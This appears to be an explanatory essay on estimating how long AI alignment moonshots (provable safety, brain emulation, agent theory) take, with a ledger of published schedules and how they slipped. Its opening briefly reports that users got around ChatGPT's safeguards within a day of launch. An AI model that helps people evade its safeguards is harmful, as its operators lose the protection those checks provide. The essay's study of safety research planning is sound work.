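# Schedule overruns in ambitious research programs, and estimating how long alignment moonshots take

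## The three kinds of program and what would count as finished

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their designers and users intend, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons this is difficult. People struggle to write down a goal that says exactly what they mean, and a system trained on a correctly stated goal may still learn a different one. Developers mostly look for such faults by testing their models before release, but testing can miss a lot. Specialists examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its launch.

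Some researchers want stronger safety methods than testing. An alignment moonshot is a research program that would largely solve the problem of making AI safe if it worked, but is unlikely to work or far from ready. Examples include proving mathematically that an AI system is safe, emulating a human brain in software, and building a theory of what agents are. A safety method helps only if it is ready before the systems that need it, so anyone deciding whether to fund a moonshot needs some idea of how long it will take. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Estimating is also hard because "provably safe" and "brain emulation" can each describe achievements of very different difficulty.

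### Provable safety

Provable safety programs seek a mathematical proof that an AI system's actions stay within a written specification, relative to a model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scheme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that others can check or, failing that, a bound on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

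For a robot that carries crates around a warehouse, the world model holds equations for the robot's momentum and braking, along with the range of speeds at which a person might walk into its path. The specification requires the robot to stop before it comes within half a metre of anyone. The verifier must show that the robot's controller, the software that sets its speed and direction, obeys this rule in every situation the model allows. Engineers routinely write specifications like this for robots and drones.

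The proof covers the modelled warehouse, and the real one may differ. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in a thousand, the guarantee over a thousand steps is only about 37 percent. Keeping it at 99 percent would require an ε of at most about one in 100,000.

A general-purpose AI system is a far harder case. Suppose the specification for a chatbot forbids harmful advice. Formal definitions of harm exist, but people dispute the edge cases, and whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, which the world model would have to contain. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the robot's half metre, are at level 3. A level 7 specification would encode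 everything people might want in every context.

### Brain emulation

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the workings of a particular kind of brain closely enough to behave as that brain does. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which reproduces only the outward results, possibly by other means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

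To emulate a brain, researchers need a map of the wiring between its neurons (a connectome), recordings of neural activity in a living animal, and a computer model fitted to both. The fruit fly is the clearest example. In 2024 a group at Berkeley put the wiring of a fly's roughly 140,000 neurons into a model, fed artificial sugar signals to the taste neurons and let the activity spread. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although the group had silenced most of the virtual brain and the model could not fly or learn.

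Neuroscientists have made more progress in mapping neurons than in recording their activity. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Such a map gives the number of connections from each neuron to each other neuron, but not the strength and delay of those connections or the electrical properties of the cells (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Modellers have to guess these values or infer them from recordings, and even the best single-cell recordings of a whole nervous system are limited. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, they cover roughly half.

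The link to AI safety is indirect. Some supporters hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. Schons took up the subject mainly for that sort of reason but has become less certain of it, given how fast AI is developing.

### Agent theory

Agent theory is mathematical work on what agents, goals and concepts are, meant as a foundation for alignment. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, an animal or a program. *The Plan − 2025 Update* (John, 2025) describes one route from the mathematics to a real AI system. Researchers would first work out why certain concepts suit the world so well that very different minds arrive at them. They would then use that understanding to find the concepts inside a trained AI system, choose one that describes a good goal, and make the system's internal planning process aim at it.

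A box of gas shows the sort of mathematics involved. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion grows until almost all detailed knowledge of the gas is useless for prediction. The total energy, number of molecules and volume remain useful. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would have to describe the gas with those same few quantities. John's main result so far, the theory of natural latents, generalises part of this. A natural latent is information that an observer can recover from many separate parts of a system and that also accounts for what those parts have in common.

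The theory helps identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, but it gives little guidance on the laws that connect them. John does not yet know what the next major piece will look like. A commenter on the post also questioned the later steps, doubting that concepts such as love or humour would come as naturally to an AI system as to a human. If the commenter is right, the theory could work for gases and circuits and still leave researchers with nothing suitable to aim the system at.

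### How to express a delay

A program's maturation time is the time from now until its results are good enough to use for their stated purpose. It is expressed as a probability distribution because nobody knows the exact year. An inside view is an estimate based on the details of the plan. An outside view is an estimate based on how long comparable projects took. The reference class is the set of those projects, including abandoned ones. The baseline is the dated plan used to measure delays. The overrun multiplier is the actual duration divided by the duration planned at the baseline.

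Suppose the warehouse team allows 6 months for the world model, 4 for the specification and 14 for the proof, for an inside view of 24 months. Six other teams have tried something similar. Five finished, with overrun multipliers of 1.1, 1.4, 1.5, 2 and 4, and one gave up. The median multiplier among the finishers is 1.5, which gives an outside view of 36 months. One very late project raises the mean to 2, which gives 48 months.

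The choice of baseline can hide a delay. If the warehouse team finishes in month 42, its multiplier against the original 24-month plan is 42/24, or 1.75. If the team had issued a revised plan promising completion in month 36, it could report 42/36, or about 1.17, for the same project.

### Why the finish line comes first

These estimates are meaningless until someone defines what the team must deliver. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked toward food, stopped to groom itself and ate, and its chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Anyone who had forecast a date for fly emulation then had to decide whether this demonstration counted.

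The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the walking and grooming came from routines built into the virtual body, which the brain model only switched on. Eon Systems acknowledged in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) that controllers trained to imitate real flies drove the body, and that the model largely lacked learning. Biologists at the University of Washington then attached a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that anyone has emulated a fly's brain.

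Careful definitions also differ. One edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. The web edition requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, but its minimum for an emulation does not include learning. In a later essay, Schons, a co-author of both editions, says any viable emulation must model how activity changes the brain's wiring.

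These differences could easily amount to years of work. A generic human brain model with fixed connections might reproduce short stretches of brain activity, but it could not form a lasting memory. A model that learns also needs rules for how its connections change, which researchers would have to discover and test. A model that preserves a particular person, which Sandberg and Bostrom call a person emulation, requires detailed data from that person's brain. Schons expects the first emulations to pool data from many people, so they would not reproduce any one person.

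One large program in provable safety has changed what would count as finished. Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the program's then director described a shift toward a general toolkit for verification. Ammann, who now directs the program, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on the checks had become less likely. The change may well have been sensible, but delivering the toolkit would not settle whether a forecast made in 2024 about the original goal was right.

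### A ladder of four stages

A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by attaching each date to a stage. The table lists four stages for each program, and the final stage is the most ambitious version of the goal.

| Stage | Provable safety | Brain emulation | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core idea settled | Researchers can express the relevant parts of the world, and harm, in a formal language | Researchers know which biological details an emulation needs | Theorems establish which concepts capable learners form and how to recognise them |
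| Small demonstration | A proof covers one controller or program in a working machine | An emulated fly or larval fish learns and matches the real animal's brain activity | The theory correctly predicts how a small neural network represents a known concept |
| Full scale | A proof covers a general-purpose AI system in open-ended settings | An emulated human brain learns | Researchers find and redirect the goals of a leading AI system |
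| Used in practice | Developers release such systems with proofs that outsiders check | Emulated brains do safety research or form the basis of safer AI | Developers set the goals of deployed systems this way, and the goals hold |

A program's place on the ladder depends on its goal. Verified control software is already far up the ladder. In a project run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components, such as the seL4 operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Ammann distinguishes progress in "scale", which is how close verified products come to deployment, from progress in "scope", which is the range of systems that researchers can model at all. The helicopter result was progress in scale. A verified general AI needs much more scope, because the proof would have to cover people, chance and learned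 components.

The core idea of provable safety is still unsettled for that larger goal. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that an AI system learns for itself and a verifier can analyse. Early results support parts of the proposal, such as learning a model with a measurable error, but the proposal as a whole is still a vision.

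The stages need not come strictly in order. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out which biological details matter by building emulations of worms, fish and flies and seeing which ones fail. In that case, the small demonstrations would settle brain emulation's core idea. Agent theory has less opportunity to work this way, although John checks the mathematics against ordinary physical systems. Natural latents are a partial result within the first stage.

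NASA devised technology readiness levels in 1974 to buy technologies at different stages of development for large space missions. The scale has nine levels, which the National Academies list in *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels*. At level 1 researchers have reported the basic principles, at level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in a relevant environment, and at level 9 the finished system has flown successful missions. The levels are most useful for complex engineering projects that combine several partly developed technologies, according to KTN's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL)*. Brain emulation, with its microscopes and recording devices, fits that description quite well.

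Theory does not fit the technology readiness scale. Under the criteria in NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a technology leaves level 1 once its underlying research has appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. An agent theorist could meet that criterion by publishing a first theorem, with most of the theory still missing. The middle levels involve testing hardware in the laboratory and then in realistic conditions, and a theorem has no equivalent stages. Its usefulness depends on how much it covers and whether its assumptions hold for real AI systems, and the levels measure neither.

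### Two questions behind one date

Even with the stage fixed, a single date runs together how long the program takes if it works and whether it works at all. The never-probability is the probability that a program does not reach its goal however long it runs. Write q for that probability, and F(t) for the probability that a program which does succeed has finished by time t. The probability of having the results by time t is then

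(1 − q) × F(t).

In the warehouse example, three of the five teams that finished did so within 1.5 times their planned duration, so F is 60 percent at that point. If the team that gave up would never have succeeded, q is one in six, and the probability of having a result by then is 50 percent.

For a moonshot, q, the probability that the program never finishes, may be much larger. If q is 60 percent, the chance of success never rises above 40 percent, so the program has no median finishing date. A researcher who answers "twenty years" about such a program can only mean how long it will take if it works.

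The distinction also affects what a funder should do. One program might have an 80 percent chance of never working, but be certain to finish within twenty years if it does work. Another might be sure to work eventually, but have only a 20 percent chance of finishing in that time. Both offer a 20 percent chance of a result within twenty years. Waiting longer than that helps only the second program, while an early experiment that exposes a fatal flaw would save most of the money that would otherwise be spent on the first.

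Schons says the essay's estimates for mouse and human brains are "conditional on success" with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, which nobody has yet achieved. Anyone who repeats the date for the human brain without that condition makes it sound like a prediction that the program will succeed.

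## Published schedules for provable-safety, theory and company alignment programs, and how they fared

Researchers and companies have published a handful of dated plans for making AI safe, and some are old enough to compare with what happened. When a plan misses its date because the work is taking longer than expected, the overrun multiplier measures the delay, but the date is no longer a useful baseline if the people in charge have decided to make something else.

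### Davidad's roadmap for provable safety

In December 2022 David Dalrymple, known as davidad, published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which proposed a way to build a powerful AI system with proofs about its behaviour. The proposal already included the world model, specification and verifier of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the later paper on which Dalrymple was lead author. AI models would help people write the world model, representatives of the affected groups would agree on the specification, and an AI system would learn its strategy inside that model.

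The plan depends on several hypotheses. The most demanding is probably that people can build a sufficiently accurate world model and still understand it. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie thought this would be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Davidad expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

That explanation appeared in April 2023, with a roadmap in four stages:

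1. Small academic projects and proofs of concept, in the third quarter of 2023.
2. First projects inside AI companies, in the fourth quarter of 2023.
3. A formal agreement among AI companies to invest more in the approach, in late 2024 or 2025 and no later than 2028.
4. An international consortium to build the system, by 2029.

The roadmap assumes everything goes as fast as possible, so its dates belong at the early end of the range of plausible dates. It ends when the consortium forms and gives no date for a finished system.

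Davidad told one reader that the plan was only about 30 percent likely to work in time. That figure combines the chance that the approach works at all with the chance that it works soon enough, or (1 − q) × F(t) in the earlier notation. He did not give the two probabilities separately. Another reader guessed that the world simulation alone would take closer to 60 years than 6.

About two years later Segerie reviewed the roadmap and judged it on track institutionally and behind technically. Davidad had won a large budget at ARIA and had recruited well-known co-authors, which was much more than Segerie had expected. The early research was mostly missing. Language models could more or less write models in a formal language by then, but Segerie credited general AI progress for that. Nobody had produced the planned heuristics for the verifier, or the toy version of the whole method in a video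 game, an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario". (Infra-Bayesian reasoning uses a whole set of probability distributions and plans for the worst one in the set.)

Segerie worried most about the missing prototype, since someone should already have built one if it was easy to build, and people needed to know if it was hard. A commenter on davidad's original proposal had also asked for a minimal example, and reported that davidad agreed one should be possible and had it on his list. It is unclear what would have counted as a prototype. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year with Vanessa Kosoy, one of its inventors, had no idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be, and Kosoy could not guess either.

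Stage 1 of the April 2023 roadmap called for researchers to "figure out the meta ontology theory" by the end of the third quarter, a little over five months later. This meant developing a common mathematical language in which models from different sciences can be written and combined. In May 2026, 37 months after the roadmap appeared, Ammann still listed such a language among the aims of ARIA's program. The overrun multiplier for this step was therefore already roughly seven, and it will keep growing until the work is done. That number is inflated because the roadmap's schedule was a best case, and a few months of internships may never have been meant to settle the whole theory. Even so, the work has grown into a research area with its own budget.

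Segerie was more generous about stage 3, calling the agreement "almost here" because davidad had ARIA's money and a manifesto with famous signatories. But the roadmap called for AI companies to commit their own resources, and a government grant does not meet that requirement. The companies had announced no such agreement by December 2026, which was past the target of late 2024 or 2025 but within the outer limit of 2028. Stage 2 was dropped because Segerie thought ARIA's funding had made it pointless.

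### Safeguarded AI: an end date that held and a goal that did not

By March 2024 davidad had marked the original proposal as largely outdated and pointed readers to his plan for ARIA. The Next Web (2024) reported the launch of that program, Safeguarded AI, in April. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the budget at £59 million over four years.

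The original thesis, which davidad wrote and Ammann later replaced, centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether another AI agent will stay within agreed limits. The program had to build a language and platform for models and proofs. It also had to train a controller for a complex system in simulation, and that controller had to outperform existing ones and have verified safety bounds. Some organisation then had to run a system of this kind in production. Davidad hoped the program would end with a convincing proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

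That schedule was for a demonstration. The original thesis set an upper limit of 15 years for the whole path to safe, transformative AI. A chart in the thesis put the perceived time needed at 30 years of research, and suggested that a successful program would lower the perceived time to 13 years and the actual time to 10.

These figures came from a model of whether rival AI developers would agree to cooperate, which took the length of the wait as an input. Developers who accept the safer path earn only a fraction of the usual profit until the research is finished. If future income is discounted at 5.33 percent a year, the first ten years account for about 40 percent of the total value of the usual profit and later years for about 60 percent. Developers who keep 16.9 percent of the profit for ten years and all of it afterwards therefore keep 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.169, or about 66 percent, of the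 total value. If the wait is 30 years and they keep only 3 percent during it, they end up with about 23 percent. The argument works only if the wait is short, but it includes no evidence that the research can be done in ten years.

Work began roughly as planned. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that Oxford was leading two of the nine teams working on applications. One team outside Oxford interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed toolkit projects of 27 and 30 months, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue.

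Davidad later told colleagues that they would probably select no team for the main machine-learning award, he recalled in the November 2025 interview that ARIA published. He had come to expect ordinary AI development to supply many of the abilities that such a team would have built. ARIA's technology chief asked whether they could just stop, and they did. The £18 million set aside for that work, about 30 percent of the whole budget, went to the toolkit.

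In 2026 ARIA also cancelled its second round of applications in physical systems, though the first-round projects could run to their scheduled end. ARIA had intended the applications to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general chat interface. That made sense if developers might hold back the riskiest systems, but ARIA concluded from events that they would not. Davidad became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director.

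In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann widened the scope of the toolkit, which had been aimed mainly at controlling physical systems. It is now also meant to let large numbers of AI agents produce machine-checked proofs about software, hardware and scientific models. Ammann narrowed the first demonstrations to cybersecurity. Eight projects share £22 million. A funding call under Ammann is for security-critical software components built in eight-week cycles. Ammann expects the most important uses to come from other people after the program closes.

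Almost none of these changes were delays. Ammann gives the program's dates as mid-2024 to the end of 2027, which is close to the original four years. Cancelling the machine-learning work, dropping the second round and moving to cybersecurity were changes of goal, and the change of director was neither a delay nor a change of goal. Safeguarded AI is on schedule if judged only by its end date, but it no longer plans to show a gatekeeper controlling part of a power grid by then.

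ARIA changed its goals in response to the speed of AI progress elsewhere, whereas projects often change theirs because the work turns out to be harder than expected. It is now impossible to know whether the original demonstrations could have been ready by 2028.

### The Plan, five years on

John Wentworth, who signs the yearly updates on agent theory as "John", published *The Plan* in December 2021. *The Plan* proposed clearing up the basic confusions about what agents are, then building an AI system that learns human values and acts on them. Wentworth gave it a better than even chance of working in time.

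"In time" meant before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. Wentworth's median guess for AGI was 10 to 15 years away, or 2031 to 2036. An estimate of how long the research itself would take appeared only a year later, when *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) disclosed a private inside view of about eight years. Wentworth had expected about three years for the core theory and five to make it work in practice, with some overlap. Counted from December 2021, the theory would be ready around the end of 2024 and the whole plan around the end of 2029.

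The two forecasts are easy to confuse. The 2022 update itself describes the plan as optimistic about solving alignment "in the next 10-15 (well, now 9-14) years", which is the plan's forecast window for AGI. If AGI now looks closer than it did in 2021, the research is less likely to finish in time, even if it is exactly on schedule.

Wentworth tried to correct for the planning fallacy. The better-than-even odds were an outside view that allowed for unpleasant surprises. *The Plan* also allows extra time for a smaller project. If AGI were suddenly close, Wentworth would stop doing theory and build something from whatever was known. That would probably take under 12 months, but *The Plan* allows 18 to 24.

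For his first checkable milestone, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions, the concepts that very different minds would arrive at, ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. That "basically didn't happen". An attempt on the Game of Life, a simple simulated world made of cells on a grid, failed, but a more limited experiment on an image-generating network went well. Conferences, workshops and training new researchers took up much of the year.

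Despite the missed milestone, Wentworth cut the estimated time remaining from eight years to seven, as if everything had gone to plan, and thought progress might even be slightly ahead. Theory had moved faster than expected, and practical application slightly slower. Wentworth noted that this pattern can be a warning that a theory is losing touch with reality, but considered the gap too small to worry about yet. That may have been right, but outsiders could check the missed milestone, while the progress that made up for it was largely a matter of Wentworth's own judgement.

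Wentworth's goal also changed. In 2021 he was aiming for an AI system that learns human values in full. By late 2022 he wanted to look inside AI systems first and see which goals they could represent naturally, with corrigibility (roughly, willingness to be corrected) as one candidate. His day-to-day research stayed the same because each of these goals needed a theory of abstraction.

By the end of 2025, the theory work planned for three years had run for four. Wentworth described natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. The search for the next one was "wide open". The overrun multiplier was therefore at least 4/3, or about 1.3, and it will be at least 5/3, or about 1.7, if the core pieces are still missing in December 2026. One commenter, who admitted to not having followed the work in detail since mid-2024, thought progress looked slow compared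 with how close Wentworth had claimed to be.

In December 2021 Wentworth made a larger forecast, now falling due, that alignment research would acquire a paradigm within about five years. This meant a general roadmap and a set of tools for a field whose researchers did not yet know which questions to ask. One likely route was a method for extracting all the natural abstractions from a trained network, which Wentworth compared to the arrival of the thermometer in the study of heat. The 2025 update describes no such method, and it calls the question of how networks represent the world even less well understood than the physical side of the theory.

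*The Plan* is open to interpretation. Wentworth expected "at the very least" to have a workable paradigm personally, but was less sure that others would adopt it. A generous judge could say that natural latents and a list of known bottlenecks are the beginnings of such a paradigm. As a forecast about the whole field, *The Plan* has failed or will have failed within weeks.

In the 2022 update, Wentworth also gave a 40 percent chance that within one to two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems, did grow, but the field as a whole kept working on many other things. Wentworth had given that outcome a 60 percent chance, so this forecast can hardly count as a miss.

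### MIRI's research push

In *The Plan*, Wentworth responds to concerns about agent theory's slow record. The obvious comparison was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had worked on the subject for years. Wentworth thought MIRI had mostly asked slightly wrong questions in slightly wrong ways, because it wanted to design an AI with particular guarantees and treated the general study of agents as secondary.

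*The Plan* gives the example of a problem about agents that copy themselves. MIRI framed it as one proof system proving things about its successor. Wentworth saw it as a starting point for a model of evolution that researchers could check against real organisms. The argument is reasonable, but it is an inside-view reason for excluding the closest member of the reference class, and five years later Wentworth's own search for foundations is still going.

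In 2017 MIRI began a push into new research directions, most of which it kept private. In December 2020 it said publicly that the push had largely failed, in the sense that its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had announced no finishing date, so there is no delay to calculate. But the episode is useful as a case in which a well-regarded team worked for about three years and then stopped without the result it wanted. Most reference classes omit such cases because few organisations announce them.

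### Two promises from AI companies

OpenAI made the most explicit promise. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it at very large scale to do the rest of the work.

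In December 2023 the team published its best-known experiment, in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one, which often outperformed its supervisor. Five months later Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. It had existed for 10 of its planned 48 months.

The deadline of July 2027 is still seven months away, and OpenAI still does alignment research, but the team that was supposed to meet the deadline no longer exists. Its closure shows that a program inside a company can end for reasons that no breakdown of the research steps would include, but it is little help in estimating how long the technical problem takes.

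Anthropic's target date has not yet passed. In April 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. Read strictly, that means by the start of 2027, which is less than four weeks away. Most readers would probably allow until the end of 2027, about 13 months away.

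In the same essay, Amodei gives a later forecast, saying he would bet strongly that something like a full brain scan for AI models will arrive within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. The earlier date was a company goal, set out of concern that very powerful AI might arrive before the scan did. The bet is therefore a better guide than the goal to how long the research will take to mature.

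Anthropic has since used interpretability in checking models before release, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. This is progress, but helping with a check falls well short of reliably finding most problems. "Most" is also hard to measure when nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can plant known faults and count how many the tools find, as Anthropic had done on a small scale before Amodei wrote the essay. Setting a pass mark for such a test would make the target checkable.

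### How much the ledger can show

The table sets the promises beside their outcomes. Dates marked "about" are counted forward from a stated number of years.

| Program | Promise | Due | State in December 2026 | Delay or change of goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidad's roadmap (April 2023) | Early research and proofs of concept | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly missed; common modelling language still an aim in May 2026 | Delay |
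| | Projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Skipped | Change of route |
| | Companies agree to invest | Late 2024 or 2025; 2028 at the latest | No agreement announced | Delay; outer limit still open |
| | International consortium | 2029 | Not yet due | |
| Safeguarded AI (early 2024) | Gatekeeper proof of concept in one domain | About 2028 | Toolkit and cybersecurity instead, ending in 2027 | Change of goal |
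| The Plan (December 2021) | Algorithms for finding abstractions | First half of 2022 | Missed | Delay |
| | Core theory (disclosed in 2022) | About the end of 2024 | One foothold; next "wide open" in late 2025 | Delay |
| | A paradigm for the field | About December 2026 | No sign of one in the 2025 update | Delay |
| | Theory working in practice (disclosed in 2022) | About the end of 2029 | Not yet due | |
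| MIRI's push (2017) | No public date | None | Given up in 2020 | Abandoned |
| Superalignment (July 2023) | Core technical problems solved | July 2027 | Team dissolved in May 2024 | Abandoned |
| Anthropic's interpretability target (April 2025) | Reliable detection of most model problems | 2027 | Still being pursued | |

Six of these dates have passed, counting the paradigm forecast, and all six were missed. If the dates were independent and each had the same chance p of being met, the probability of missing all six would be (1 − p)⁶, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 39 percent. Under those assumptions, the record would be fairly strong evidence that such dates are not usually met.

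But the six dates come from only two programs, and dates within a program tend to slip together. If the dates are treated as two observations, the same calculation rules out only values of p above about 78 percent. One of the two programs also used a deliberately best-case roadmap. The sample is too small to show how often alignment schedules slip or by how much.

These cases provide slightly more evidence about how plans end. Davidad declared his original proposal largely outdated 11 months after the roadmap appeared. Safeguarded AI kept its first goal for about 21 months, Superalignment lasted 10 months, and MIRI's push lasted about three years. Only The Plan and Anthropic's target are still active with something close to their original aims, and The Plan has changed its target once. Forecasters therefore have to allow for programs being abandoned or redirected before their due dates, as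 well as finishing late.

None of these programs has reached its final goal, so the ledger has no overrun multiplier for a whole program. It has only minimum multipliers for two unfinished steps, nearly seven for davidad's modelling language and about 1.3 for Wentworth's core theory as of late 2025.

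## Published schedules for brain emulation, and how they fared

Researchers have published predicted dates for brain emulation since at least 2008. Several forecasts date the parts of the work separately, so readers can see which parts delayed the rest.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. How soon anyone can emulate a human brain depends heavily on how much biology the emulation must include, so they set out eleven levels of detail. At level 4, the software tracks when each neuron fires and the state of each connection. Level 5 adds the voltages and currents within the cell, and level 6 adds its chemistry. Most people at the workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail between 4 and 6.

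For each level, the roadmap estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to perform and when $1 million would buy such a computer. It gives two dates, because supercomputers were improving faster than ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: firing of neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical state of the cell | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
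| 6: chemistry of the cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

A budget of $1 billion brings the dates forward by about 11 years on the supercomputer trend and 19 years on the other trend. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. The dates cover only the computer and don't include time for scanning a brain or working out how its cells behave.

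The level 4 dates are old enough to check. In 2022, Frontier became the first computer in the official supercomputer rankings to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second, and it cost about $600 million. That was three years later than the supercomputer trend implied, at 600 times the price. The ordinary trend was much closer, implying 2023 for a billion-dollar budget.

The hardware therefore arrived at roughly the date given in the more cautious estimate, but without a brain emulation. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120 of natural speed. The team had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells. Sandberg and Bostrom had named computing power and money for scanning as the most likely constraints. Schons now thinks the main difficulty is getting the biological data needed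 to set each model neuron's properties.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who ran the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, made a much bolder forecast in July 2009. *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, by Fildes, reports that he told a conference in Oxford about building a detailed, working artificial human brain and said "we can do it in 10 years". He added that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to give a talk.

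Markram knew that simulating a large number of neurons was not enough. Later that year, when an IBM researcher announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, Markram attacked the claim in an open letter, complaining that IBM's model neurons were far too simple. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* describes the episode.

Blue Brain had not built an artificial human brain by its target date of July 2019. Its best-known result by then was a model of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, published in 2015. Measured from 2009, the overrun multiplier is now at least 1.7.

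The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, in effect restarted the ten-year schedule. Markram helped found it and led it at first, and its headline goal was to simulate the human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow aims and its management. After a mediator's report, Markram lost control of the project in 2015, and it shifted toward building shared research tools.

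The project spent about €600 million in total. It delivered a detailed atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-like circuits, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors have been testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Researchers use all of these, but none is a brain emulation. Like Safeguarded AI, the project changed its goal and then ran to its planned end, so its finishing on time isn't evidence of how long emulation takes.

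### OpenWorm and the missing data

Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. The worm has only 302 neurons, which makes it an obvious first animal to emulate. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, set out to build the whole worm in software. Its volunteers have produced a virtual body and several models of the nervous system, but have not reproduced the worm's full behaviour. Davidad, who was then planning a worm emulation of his own, said in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, and it is still open in 2026.

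The worm's map leaves out the same properties of cells and connections as the fly's, and the worm is also hard to record. Even the best recordings of a crawling worm cover less than a third of its neurons. Its head is about 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, other groups now have simulated worms that reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual environment.

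Schons argues that critics give the worm too much weight, because a small animal can be harder to record from than a larger one. That is a fair point, and OpenWorm never had much money either, so its history is a poor guide to how long a fly or a fish will take. But the worm's wiring map has been available for 40 years, so a forecast of when an animal's wiring will be mapped can't also serve as a forecast of when the animal will be emulated.

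### Waiting for the last part

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to date all the parts together. The model generates 100,000 possible futures. In each one it draws a date at random for sufficient computing power, another for scanning and a third for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates:

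T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

In the scenarios where brain emulation is achieved, the median arrival date is 2064. The middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 percent fall before 2040.

Waiting for the last part delays the result more than people might expect. If three independent parts each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2045, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. A forecast for the whole project that uses the median date for a single part will therefore usually be too early.

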